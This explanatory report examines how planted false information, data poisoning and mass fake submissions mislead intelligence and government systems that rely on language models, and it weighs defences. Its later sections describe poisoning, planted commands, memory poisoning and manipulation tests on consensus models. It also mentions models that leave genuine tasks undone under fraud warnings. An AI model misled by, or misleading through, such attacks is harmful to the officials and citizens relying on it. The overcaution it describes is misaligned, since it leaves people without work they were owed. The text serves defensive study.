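The Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944 is among the best-documented cases. Its southern part, Fortitude South, was meant to convince the German command that the main invasion would come at the Pas de Calais, the shortest sea crossing. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England under General Patton, whom the Germans expected to lead the attack. Radio operators imitated its signals traffic, and the Allies placed dummy landing craft in harbours where German aircraft could photograph them. Double agents under British control sent matching reports.

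The most important agent was Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, a Spaniard who claimed to run a network of 27 informants that he and his British case officer had invented. Three days after the landings, Garbo told his German handlers that Normandy was a diversion to draw their reserves away from Calais. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much Garbo influenced that decision, since the German command already expected an attack there.

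The deception plan deliberately used that existing expectation. Under Magruder's principle, a rule in US Army deception doctrine, it is easier to strengthen a belief the target already holds than to change it. Another rule, Jones's dilemma, says that a target with more sources is harder to deceive, but that the deception becomes more convincing as the deceiver controls more of those sources. Britain had an unusual advantage. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that coordinated the double agents, wrote in *The Double-Cross System* that the British in effect ran the German spy network in their country. The British also read enciphered German messages, so they could see which parts of the story had worked.

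A variation on the earlier example of copied posts shows how far such control can distort an estimate. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an honest channel reports it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. Each channel that reports the claim multiplies the odds by 4. Now allow a 5% chance that, if the claim is false, an opponent controls every channel and makes them all report it. The likelihood ratio for n channels that agree is then:

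0.8ⁿ ÷ (0.95 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.05)

| Channels that all report the claim | Probability it is true, ignoring deception | Probability it is true, with a 5% chance of deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 87% |

When the calculation allows for deception, agreement among five channels is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Honest channels miss things, so five of them would all report a true claim only a third of the time, whereas five channels controlled by the same adversary would always agree. The numbers are hypothetical, but any realistic chance of joint control limits what agreement can prove. German intelligence should have counted the double agent Garbo's 27 informants as one source, because he invented them all.

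### What changes when a model reads first

A model reads far more than a person can, which gives a deceiver more places to plant false information. The networks of propaganda sites described earlier already publish more than any human analyst would follow. They can still mislead an analyst if their output changes the summary the analyst reads.

Models also tend to treat consistent reports as if they independently confirmed each other, as Schuster and colleagues' tests with duplicated claims showed. Analysts can make the same mistake, but they usually have some idea where the reports came from and can ask.

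Human sources can now make false reports consistent more easily. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA officer, examines the problem in the March 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. Sources have always had reasons to fabricate, such as lost access or a wish for more money. But keeping up a false persona over many meetings used to take intelligence and a gift for storytelling, and convincing false documents or photographs generally required an intelligence service's help. Now a source can give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of the office and all previous reports, and get back new stories that fit. If the model ran on the source's own computer, no outside company would have a record of the exchange.

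Mulligan argues about what services should prepare for and gives no count of cases. If he is right, a report that agrees in every detail with the source's earlier reports is weaker evidence than it used to be. A triage model that compares new reports with old ones would tend to favor fabricated reports that match the earlier ones.

Summaries can also separate a claim from its source. For example, an intercept, an anonymous post, and a news story based on the post might all describe a troop movement, and a summary might use the phrase "multiple sources report". The wording is defensible, but the reader can no longer tell that there are at most two sources, or that one of them is anonymous. If someone files the summary with the original items, the next search may return it as a fourth report. Analysts call this circular reporting. It happened long before AI, but a system that summarises its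 own earlier summaries could do it continually.

Fluent writing makes these errors harder to notice. A model can present a weak hypothesis in the confident, orderly prose that analysts associate with careful work, and a tired analyst with a deadline may give it too much weight. The model's output can also frame a question before the analyst has thought about it, which is harder to undo than a wrong fact. Analysts who use the same model may reach the same wrong answer and treat their agreement as confirmation. Marking model-written passages and keeping the prompts would at least let a reviewer trace such an error afterwards.

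### Data corruption as a military strategy

If armed forces rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, the data become worth attacking. Probasco and Bresnick (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target*, an article for the website Lawfare, that this makes data corruption a possible military strategy, with potentially profound effects on civilian uses of data as well. They report that the US military uses an AI system called Maven for tasks that include targeting decisions, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting systems that support decisions on everything from logistics to cyber operations.

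The argument builds on Operation Fortitude, in which the Allies had to get false evidence past human officers who could have grown suspicious. An attacker who corrupts the data behind an analytic system may influence every assessment that draws on them, including those on subjects the attacker never considered. But such broad influence makes it hard for the attacker to predict what the system will conclude. A deception planner wants the target to do something specific, and confusion alone might lead the target to do the opposite.

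The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* makes a related argument about machine learning in general, that the United States may covertly make its rivals' AI less reliable and must expect them to try the same against its surveillance, targeting and logistics. Its examples include systems that misread terrain after training on contaminated data. Most are image and signal classifiers, so the article is better evidence of military interest in data poisoning than of any weakness in language models.

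Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a similar warning from a US special operations leader and says officials expect AI to make an already opaque information environment worse. InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a second-hand Ukrainian summary of the same report, names the leader as Admiral Frank Bradley and says he also worries that hostile AI agents might quietly alter records in intelligence databases. This would be worse than planting a false report, because the altered record would keep the name and grade of a trusted source. Checks on who wrote a report would not catch the alteration, but a protected log of every change might.

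None of this proves that a state has corrupted an intelligence service's language model. A service that discovered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Human analysts and the case for models

A fair assessment of language models should compare them with the people whose work they would take over, who have often been deceived too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies reported that the country had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all of this information came from one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. German intelligence handled him and passed on his reports. US analysts had little direct access to him and lost sight of how much depended on a single person.

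Palmieri and colleagues also conclude, from Ranade and colleagues' test of security professionals with fake threat reports, that human oversight may protect less than designers of AI systems assume. The test involved only ten people, though.

Models could help analysts detect some deception. Under Jones's dilemma, a target with many independent channels of information is harder to deceive, and a model can compare a new claim with thousands of older reports in several languages, where an analyst might remember a dozen. It could flag that five reports share the same unusual phrase, or that a source described an office as it was before a reorganisation. Mulligan recommends using AI to validate human sources, and argues that large amounts of fabricated material will make officers who can test a source in person over several years more valuable. The model has to be set to look for shared origins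 and contradictions, because one that only summarises will tend to hide them.

### What researchers have measured

Published tests provide little evidence of how models handle deliberate deception in intelligence work. Palmieri and colleagues found no study that proposed a complete verification pipeline, which they define as one that checks facts across sources, tracks where each claim came from and detects hostile content. Fourteen of the studies they reviewed dealt mainly with collecting material, six with verification and four with human review.

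More than twenty of the studies named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in an open-source intelligence system. That system, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with retrieval, had a 4% rate of unsupported statements, 92% factual accuracy and 96% citation accuracy. The researchers used a private collection of documents and did not test the system against an adversary. The figures describe errors the model introduced, so an accurate summary of a forged report, with a correct citation, would count as a success.

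The review covers only four agent systems, and their developers tested all of them in benign conditions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton thesis, went a little further by building a system that monitors posts on X about geopolitical events. The thesis reports weaknesses in handling adversarial content and in producing analysis. It also reports that the system's design affected how well the model performed.

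These gaps do not prove that models fail. Palmieri and colleagues chose their studies by expert judgement and acknowledge that another team might choose different ones. Intelligence agencies may also have tested their own systems in secret. But an agency that relies on published work has almost no evidence for letting a model verify reports by itself. The review recommends that models support collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decisions. The weakness described above would remain, because triage determines which reports analysts verify.

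### Grading the source and the claim separately

Many intelligence services grade each report with a letter for how reliable the source has been and a number for how credible the claim itself is. The scheme is usually called the Admiralty code or NATO system.

| Source reliability | Credibility of the claim |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other, independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
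| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

Suppose a clerk in a foreign port authority reports that an army brigade will move to the border by the end of the month. Most of his reports over four years have proved right, so the service grades him B for reliability. But he heard this one from a colleague who books trains, and the service knows nothing about that colleague. The grading scheme has no separate field for a secondhand source, so the analyst has to describe it in a written note.

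A Telegram channel and a news site carry the same claim, but neither independently confirms it. The site copied the channel, and the channel gives no source, so it may be repeating the same office rumour. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, so the analyst rates its credibility 3 and grades the report B3. An analyst who counted the report, the channel and the site as three independent sources might have graded it B1.

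A week later, a satellite photograph shows empty rail wagons beside the brigade's barracks. The photograph is independent of the clerk, so the grade rises to B2. It does not rise to B1 because the wagons could have another purpose, or could have been placed there to mislead anyone watching by satellite.

Then the service learns that the clerk lost his job two months ago and has been hiding it. It lowers his reliability grade to D. Only the photograph and an unsourced post now support the claim, so its credibility grade returns to 3 and the report becomes D3. The service can make this correction only because someone recorded which evidence supported each grade, instead of just writing that "several sources indicate" a move.

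The scheme has known weaknesses. Human raters tend to let one grade influence the other, so a trusted source's claims look more credible than they should. A patient deceiver can also earn a high reliability grade. The double agent Garbo sent his German handlers much true information, including a warning of the Normandy landings that arrived too late to be useful, and they trusted him enough to award him the Iron Cross.

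AuthRank, the automated source score described earlier, estimates something like the letter grade, but its designers tested it on only six examples from threat intelligence. In Schuster and colleagues' study, models sometimes reversed their own stated ranking of sources when answering questions, which suggests that a model can assign a sensible grade and then fail to apply it. Until better evidence exists, it seems safer for the people who collect a report to set the grades, and for software to attach them to every sentence based on that report, so that the model could not drop or raise them.

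### Analytic standards and sourcing rules

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards for finished analysis in US agencies. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. The directive lists possible deception among the factors that affect a source's quality. A companion directive, ICD 206, requires analysts to cite and describe their sources, so that a reader can tell a senior official's first-hand account from a rumour.

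These rules deal directly with the loss of a source's identity, as long as a model follows them. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by an intelligence unit of the US Air Force, asks how to verify that it does, but offers no results. The unit notes that a model can produce different outputs from identical inputs and may invent its sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same.

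Defense One reports that the CIA plans to have models compare drafts with its standards. A model could probably find formal faults, such as a judgement with no stated confidence or a claim with no citation, but it would be less useful against deception. A draft based on Curveball's reports could have passed such a check if it cited each report correctly and described him as an engineer with direct access.

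Even a system that cites accurately 96% of the time, as in the study above, will on average put two wrong citations in a summary with 50. An analyst would have to check all 50 sources to find them, which would use up much of the time the summary saved. The Cipher Brief describes the same bottleneck, in which an analyst may get a machine-generated correlation in seconds but then wait hours or days for someone to validate its sources.

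### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter the habit of settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, compares each one with the evidence in a table, and checks which hypotheses each item contradicts. The analyst sets aside items that fit every hypothesis, since they don't help to choose between them, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more support.

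An analyst applying the method to Fortitude would compare the hypothesis "the main attack will come at Calais" with "the main attack is in Normandy, and the Allies are faking a threat to Calais". Garbo's messages, the radio traffic and the landing craft fit both, so they don't help the analyst choose. A close look at Patton's camps by someone the Allies didn't control would have helped, but Germany had very little evidence of that kind. The method therefore works against deception only if the analyst includes deception among the hypotheses.

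In a 2018 study by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, intelligence analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses judged the usefulness of information better than a control group did, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

Tsegai and colleagues' alert investigator uses a related method, in which one copy of a model looks for evidence against another copy's verdict. It missed far fewer attacks than the other designs, which suggests that seeking contrary evidence helps. But a security log usually contains some trace of an attack for that copy to find, while a state that controls several channels will try to leave nothing that contradicts its story. Copies of one model also miss many of the same things, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

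### Checklists for detecting deception

Heuer and Randolph Pherson, another CIA veteran, published a set of questions for deciding whether to suspect deception. Analysts ask whether the opponent has a motive, an opportunity and the means to deceive, and whether it has done so in similar situations before. They ask how far the opponent could manipulate each source. They also check how consistent the evidence is and whether any of it conflicts with other reliable reporting.

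A model could help examine the opponent's past behaviour, which mostly means searching old reports. The question about manipulating sources is harder because the answer is often in closely held files about who recruited an agent and who else knows. Agencies restrict access to those files for good reason, and giving them to a triage model would create a new target.

The general warning that Kanaan and colleagues tested works somewhat like a very short checklist, and it made Gemini-3.6-Flash leave many genuine tasks undone. The tests used office notices rather than intelligence reports, so the effect may be larger or smaller in intelligence work.

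Intelligence officers have made serious errors of the same kind. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964. CIA officers who believed that Moscow had sent him to deceive them kept him in solitary confinement for about three years, and the agency later accepted him as genuine. A triage model trained to treat defectors' reports as unreliable would make this mistake less visibly, by ranking them too low for anyone to read. To detect this, an agency could have analysts regularly read a random sample of the low-ranked reports. This would take some of the hours that the model saves, but it would also let the agency estimate how many true reports it is losing.

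## False submissions in public-sector decisions

A public agency usually has to consider whatever people send, whereas an intelligence service can drop a source it distrusts. Many of the errors in what people send are unintentional. For example, someone applying for a benefit may misremember a date, or a chatbot that helps with the form may invent one.

The effect of a false submission depends on whether the agency decides each case separately or adds the submissions together. A false fact in a grant application can win that grant. A false tip can send an inspector to the wrong address, and several can make an honest firm look like a repeat offender. A company bidding for a contract can invent past work or arrange fake rival bids that make its own price look competitive. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, one invented response hardly affects a summary, but thousands can change which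 concerns the summary lists first.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or other reputable sources attributed to AI. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, but in Brazil some people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. The government introduced AI tools to detect them. Such tools help only if they look for forgery, not just AI writing, because an honest doctor may also use a model to write a certificate.

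### What agencies use models for

The UK government's Consult is among the best-documented tools. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)* explains that a language model identifies themes in the responses, then matches the themes to each response. Officials explore the results on a dashboard. In its first live use, Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* reports that Scottish officials refined the themes and also reviewed the responses by hand. They agreed with the tool in most cases, and the disagreements made almost no difference to the ranking of themes. Horton (2025), in *Government-Built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that Consult later grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours.

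Officials and ministers still make the decisions. *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a press release from the UK's technology department, DSIT, says officials will always review the themes and the sorting, but they will not read every response to a major consultation. Their review could catch a response filed under the wrong theme, but probably not one from a person who does not exist. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that Consult scored 0.76 out of 1 in the Scottish trial on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. F1 does not measure whether responses are genuine, so a tool that correctly sorted thousands of invented responses would also score well.

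In July 2026, Consult had a waitlist, with a full rollout across government planned for 2027. Councils have piloted a similar tool, PlanAI, on responses to local development plans. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) quotes a participant who called PlanAI a powerful support tool but no replacement for officers' expertise.

In the United States, agencies publish draft rules, invite comments and must respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of 42.3 million comments, reports that at least seven federal agencies use AI to help analyse public comments. Agencies are also experimenting with AI to help make the rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former officials warn courts may overturn the resulting rules.

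US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the substance of each distinct argument matters more under the law. A single comment containing a persuasive false claim could therefore do more damage than a million form letters. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to the parts of rules that agencies later changed. A model classified 11% of the comments on modified provisions, and 26% of those on added ones, as having wording that went directly into the final rule. Human reviewers checked 70 of these classifications and confirmed 80% of them.

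### Mass false comments before and after AI

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the commission received on the repeal were fake. The broadband industry had funded a $4.2 million campaign for the repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of them made up the responses, according to Common Dreams (2021). The campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments at about 50 cents each. *Millions Of Fake Comments Tainted 2017 Net Neutrality Battle* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) reports that the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the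 fraud. A single college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments opposing the repeal.

None of this required a language model, but a model can word every comment differently for very little money, which makes a campaign harder to spot.

In a more recent case, in June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator considered a plan to phase out gas appliances. More than 20,000 comments against the plan arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. When staff contacted a sample of the people named on the comments, at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026), a statement from the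 Sierra Club, which supports the clean air rules. CiviClick's founder denies using AI in the campaign, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The false names matter more than whether AI was used, since a person could have written the same comments.

Until September 2026, people could inflate a US comment count without writing the comments. The form on regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, let them enter how many others their comment represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the published total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000. The government has since removed the question from the form. A model asked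 to summarise public interest from the old totals would have repeated the error.

### How invented responses change a summary

Suppose 1,000 people respond to a consultation on banning gas boilers, and each raises one concern. Air quality comes up in 500 responses, of which 300 are copies of a charity's standard letter. Another 300 people write about cost and 200 about reliability, all in their own words. An opponent of the ban then adds 1,000 invented responses about cost.

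| Responses counted | Cost | Air quality | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest responses only | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| With 1,000 invented responses | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Duplicates removed, invented responses identical | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Duplicates removed, invented responses all different | 76% | 12% | 12% |

Removing duplicates reduces identical forgeries to one, but it also reduces the charity's 300 letters to one. Cost therefore remains the top-ranked concern, although most honest respondents cared about something else. If a model has worded each forgery differently, removing duplicates makes the distortion worse because it deletes only honest responses.

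Software can also look for near-duplicates. Spangher and colleagues grouped comments with MinHash, a method that estimates how much two texts overlap. If A and B are the sets of short word sequences in the two texts, the overlap is:

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If two letters have 100 sequences each and share 80, they have 120 distinct sequences between them, so their overlap is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. A thorough paraphrase may share almost no sequences with the original. Lowering the threshold would catch more paraphrases but also merge more honest comments that happen to use similar phrases.

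A better approach is to group the copies but keep the count, so that the summary reports one letter with 300 signatories. Officials can then check whether the signatories are real and decide how much weight the letter deserves. Minority views need separate attention, because *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that model-written summaries tend to under-represent them even when nobody is cheating. In the example, the share of responses about reliability drops from a fifth to about a tenth, and a short summary might leave the issue out.

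### Tests with manipulated submissions

There appears to be no published test of false submissions against Consult, PlanAI or any US agency's comment tool. The closest is in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), which tested models that write a consensus statement from a handful of opinions. The opinions came from a 2023 UK experiment, and the vulnerability test covered 62 public policy questions. The attacks used five rhetorical styles, including false expert endorsements and invented statistics.

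The models were widely vulnerable, especially when opinions were almost evenly divided. Attacks worded as rational instructions were among the most effective. A defence that combined an injection detector, a structured record of each opinion and further training substantially reduced the failures.

These results don't transfer directly to a large consultation. Each group had only three to six opinions, so a single attacker had far more influence than one respondent among 50,000 would. Many of the attacks also combined a false claim with an instruction to the model, so the results don't show the effect of false claims alone. The defence enforces majority rule, so it would not help against an attacker who submits enough fake opinions to form the majority.

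In a better-known kind of failure, the AI tool itself produces the false information. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government in 2025 for a $440,000 report in which AI tools had inserted made-up references. Checking every reference before publication would prevent this, but it would not expose an applicant who lies about income.

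### Choosing a model

A model can also distort honest submissions if it leans towards one group's views. Spangher and colleagues asked models for feedback on proposed rules and compared it with real comments. Most models' feedback was closest to the government's views, matching up to 68% of its claims, and furthest from those of labour unions, matching as little as 26%. The models were giving their own feedback, so the result does not prove that they would summarise other people's comments unfairly. An agency could test for that by having a model summarise comments with a known mix of views.

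In the United States, the debate about slant has focused on Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions.

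The report's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and coding. None of these examples shows that a Chinese model has skewed a public decision. In the chatbot audits described earlier, DeepSeek repeated false pro-China claims about as often as one French and one American rival did. A slant on such subjects would matter more in a consultation on trade with China than in a housing application.

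A ban would remove one possible source of slant, but it would not make the replacement model any harder to mislead with false information. Contractors would also lose access to cheap models that they can run on their own computers. Enforcement would be difficult because, as the chairs point out, anyone can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into another product. So they also recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside each product.

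### Safeguards and honest applicants

The most useful safeguard for an individual application is a record that the applicant cannot write, such as a tax return or a hospital's own file. South Korea, for example, introduced a service that checks whether case numbers in court filings are genuine. Schmitz and colleagues also suggest filling in forms with data the government already holds, which saves honest applicants work and leaves fewer fields to falsify.

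Official records contain errors too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are false, and a check against records flags 90 of them along with 3% of the honest ones. That is 297 honest applications, more than three-quarters of all those flagged. A mismatch should therefore lead to a question from staff, not an automatic refusal. A general warning to the model about fraud would be a poor substitute for the check, because such warnings can make models leave genuine tasks undone.

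Strong identity checks would have stopped most of the fake comments of 2017, and they let an agency limit how many submissions each person makes. But they don't stop real people from lying, and they exclude people without the right documents and discourage tips from employees who need to stay anonymous. Fees and in-person appointments deter poor and less digitally skilled people most, and many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications. Officials in Japan have blocked comments on energy policy by internet address, and authorities there and in Germany have dismissed consultation responses in batches. These blunter measures can silence honest people who share a network or a template with the offenders.

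If the agency had to give reasons and cite a source for each fact it relied on, staff and applicants could see which evidence determined the outcome. A business penalized because of a false tip could then dispute the tip, though the agency might have to withhold some details to protect an informant. But as in intelligence work, citations take time to check and do not show whether the cited document is forged.

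Appeals correct some wrongful refusals, but applicants have no reason to appeal when a false application succeeds. A losing bidder may challenge a contract won with invented experience, but there is usually no rival to challenge a wrongly paid benefit. Appeals are also getting more expensive for the state. Schmitz and colleagues cite German social courts that largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

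Staff can find some of the remaining errors by checking a random sample. If a share f of comments is forged, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one forgery is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of comments are forged, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one forgery, whether the agency received 2,000 comments or 2 million. When the agency contacts the supposed authors, honest ones need to do little more than send a short reply. This check works less well if many don't answer, because victims of impersonation may be more eager to reply than genuine authors, and some addresses may belong to nobody. For applications, as with low-ranked intelligence reports, the sample should include some that the model did not flag, and staff should check their claims against outside records.

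## Official guidance and safeguards for the whole system

Security agencies and professional bodies have published a lot of advice on language models since 2025. Most of it covers hidden commands, tampered data and models' own mistakes, but not false statements that contain no command and appear in files nobody has tampered with. An organisation can therefore follow the advice closely and still be easy to mislead.

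### What official bodies advise

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers poisoned document collections and cites research in which a single planted document served several hostile aims. But most of the remedies it lists for these attacks deal with instructions. Developers can train models to prioritize some instructions over others, filter instructions out of outside text, or tell the model to ignore them. None of these would remove a document that contains false claims but no instructions.

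The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, addresses false content directly, but mainly in training data. It treats deliberately inserting inaccurate information as a form of data poisoning. Its recommended safeguards include fact-checking, comparing sources and recording where data came from.

Six agencies from five countries then addressed AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on May 1. They advise that agents should consider how far each data source can be trusted, and that operators should confirm critical outputs against several sources. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to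 keep adopting AI for cyber defence, starting with lower-risk uses. Neither document settles whether closing a security alert is low-risk.

The six agencies recommend using OWASP's lists and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks, to plan defences, but warn that these may miss attacks specific to AI agents.

### Two meanings of "misinformation"

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its main list on August 3. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking. The rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap for any item on the list.

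The incident data do not show how often people plant false information. OWASP's term covers a model's own errors, such as Invicti's example of a model inventing a software flaw and filing an urgent ticket about it. An incident record may not show whether the model made up the false information or read it somewhere.

The two problems can also combine when attackers exploit a model's own errors. In one scenario from OWASP's 2025 entry, attackers look for software package names that coding assistants often invent, then publish malicious packages under those names. A developer who follows the assistant's advice installs the malicious package.

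Standard lists of software flaws are little help with misinformation. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched OWASP's ten risks for 2025 to MITRE's list of software weaknesses, and misinformation was the only one with no equivalent. They say this is because it comes from how models generate text, not from a fault in the software.

Invicti quotes the new edition's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. The table lists the main measures for doing this.

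| Measure | Effect on a planted command | Effect on a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Often stops it | None |
| Recording and signing sources | Stops it if the source is forged or the text altered | The same |
| Limiting tools and permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Second-channel confirmation | Stops actions that need confirming | Stops it if the second channel is independent |
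| Human review | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on what the reviewer can check |

### Separating instructions from data

Software can wrap each document or log field in tags that label it as untrusted. Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's request and both outrank anything in a document. A filter can look for phrases that resemble commands, but David C advises against relying on lists of banned phrases because attackers can reword a command in endless ways.

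A stronger design, which NIST mentions, uses two models with different permissions. The first model reads outside text but has no tools. It can only fill in a fixed form, which software checks and passes to the second model. The second model has the tools but never sees the original text.

Suppose the first model reads an email about work on a server and fills in a form with the server's name, the reason for the work and the finishing time. If the reason has to come from a list of five, a command hidden in the email can't get through. But if the email falsely describes the work as maintenance, the form will give "maintenance" as the reason. The form may even make the claim look more reliable, because it leaves out the odd wording and unfamiliar sender that could have made a reader suspicious. Adding a field for who made the claim would restore some of that information.

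### Recording and signing where data came from

Provenance is the recorded history of a piece of data, including who created it and who changed it. The NSA and its partners recommend protecting that history with cryptography, which works roughly as follows:

1. The author's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document.
2. The author signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
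3. The organisation that receives the document checks the signature and enters the document in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions or edits.
4. Anyone who revises the document signs the new version, which gets its own entry.
5. Before the model uses the document, software computes the hash again and rejects the document if the code has changed.

Suppose an inspector who never visited a bridge files a signed report that it passed inspection on March 3. The signature is genuine, the hash matches and the ledger shows no changes. The report contains no commands, and the software has correctly labelled it as data. If a model summarises the report accurately, the transport agency will read that the bridge passed. The NSA and its partners acknowledge this limit for content credentials, a type of signed label for media files. They say these credentials cannot by themselves show whether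 content is "true".

A signature establishes who made the claim, or at least whose key signed it. A forger can't produce a ministry's signature without stealing its key, so a signed notice is much stronger evidence than one with only the ministry's heading. Once the agency learns that the inspector lied, it can also use the ledger to find every summary that relied on the inspector's reports.

Many honest sources, including anonymous informants, will never sign anything, so labelling unsigned material as unverified loses less than rejecting it.

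Hashes can protect training data from an attacker who buys an expired web domain and replaces its pages. The NSA and its partners say this attack can cost as little as $60 for some datasets. Hashes don't protect against pages that were false from the start. Where no trusted original exists, the agencies suggest accepting only content that appears on many websites. That would stop a lone forger, but could favour a propaganda network such as Pravda.

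They also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Given Souly and colleagues' results, this may do little against hidden triggers, but it may work better against false facts.

### Limiting tools and permissions

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, the software turns off the payment tool while a stranger's email is in the model's input. The rule works equally well against commands and false claims because it depends on who wrote the text, not on its content.

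Applied strictly, the rule would prevent a model from closing most security alerts, because logs often contain text from outsiders, who have no right to close anything. The model could sort alerts but would have to leave every decision to an analyst. That would lose most of the time the model saves, so a policy gate is a useful compromise.

An agent's permissions also tend to grow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent whose owner gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems to avoid delays. The owner checks those permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step. The agencies advise giving an agent only the access its task needs and checking that access on every request.

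An agent's permission to save notes also needs limits. OWASP's list of risks for agents (2025) includes memory poisoning, in which planted content changes an agent's behaviour long after the original exchange. If an agent saves a false claim from a stranger's email as a note, it may rely on the claim a month later, when the email is no longer in its input and its payment tool is back on. Software can prevent this by storing the email author's name with the note and applying the same restrictions when the agent reads the note as when it read the email.

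Limits on tools offer no protection to someone who reads a false summary and acts on it.

### Confirming through a second channel

Second-channel confirmation tests the claim itself against a source that its author does not control. In the bridge example, suppose the agency wants to lift a weight limit because of the inspector's report. The check would have four steps:

1. The software identifies the claim on which the action depends, namely that someone inspected the bridge on March 3.
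2. It finds a second source in the agency's own records, such as the site's gate log or the site manager's number. It does not use contact details from the report.
3. A member of staff, or the software, asks that source whether the inspection took place.
4. The agency lifts the limit only if the answer confirms the report. It treats no answer as unconfirmed.

The software should start this process itself, because the models in Wu and colleagues' test were allowed to consult other websites but never did. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say designers or operators should require human approval rather than leave that choice to the agent.

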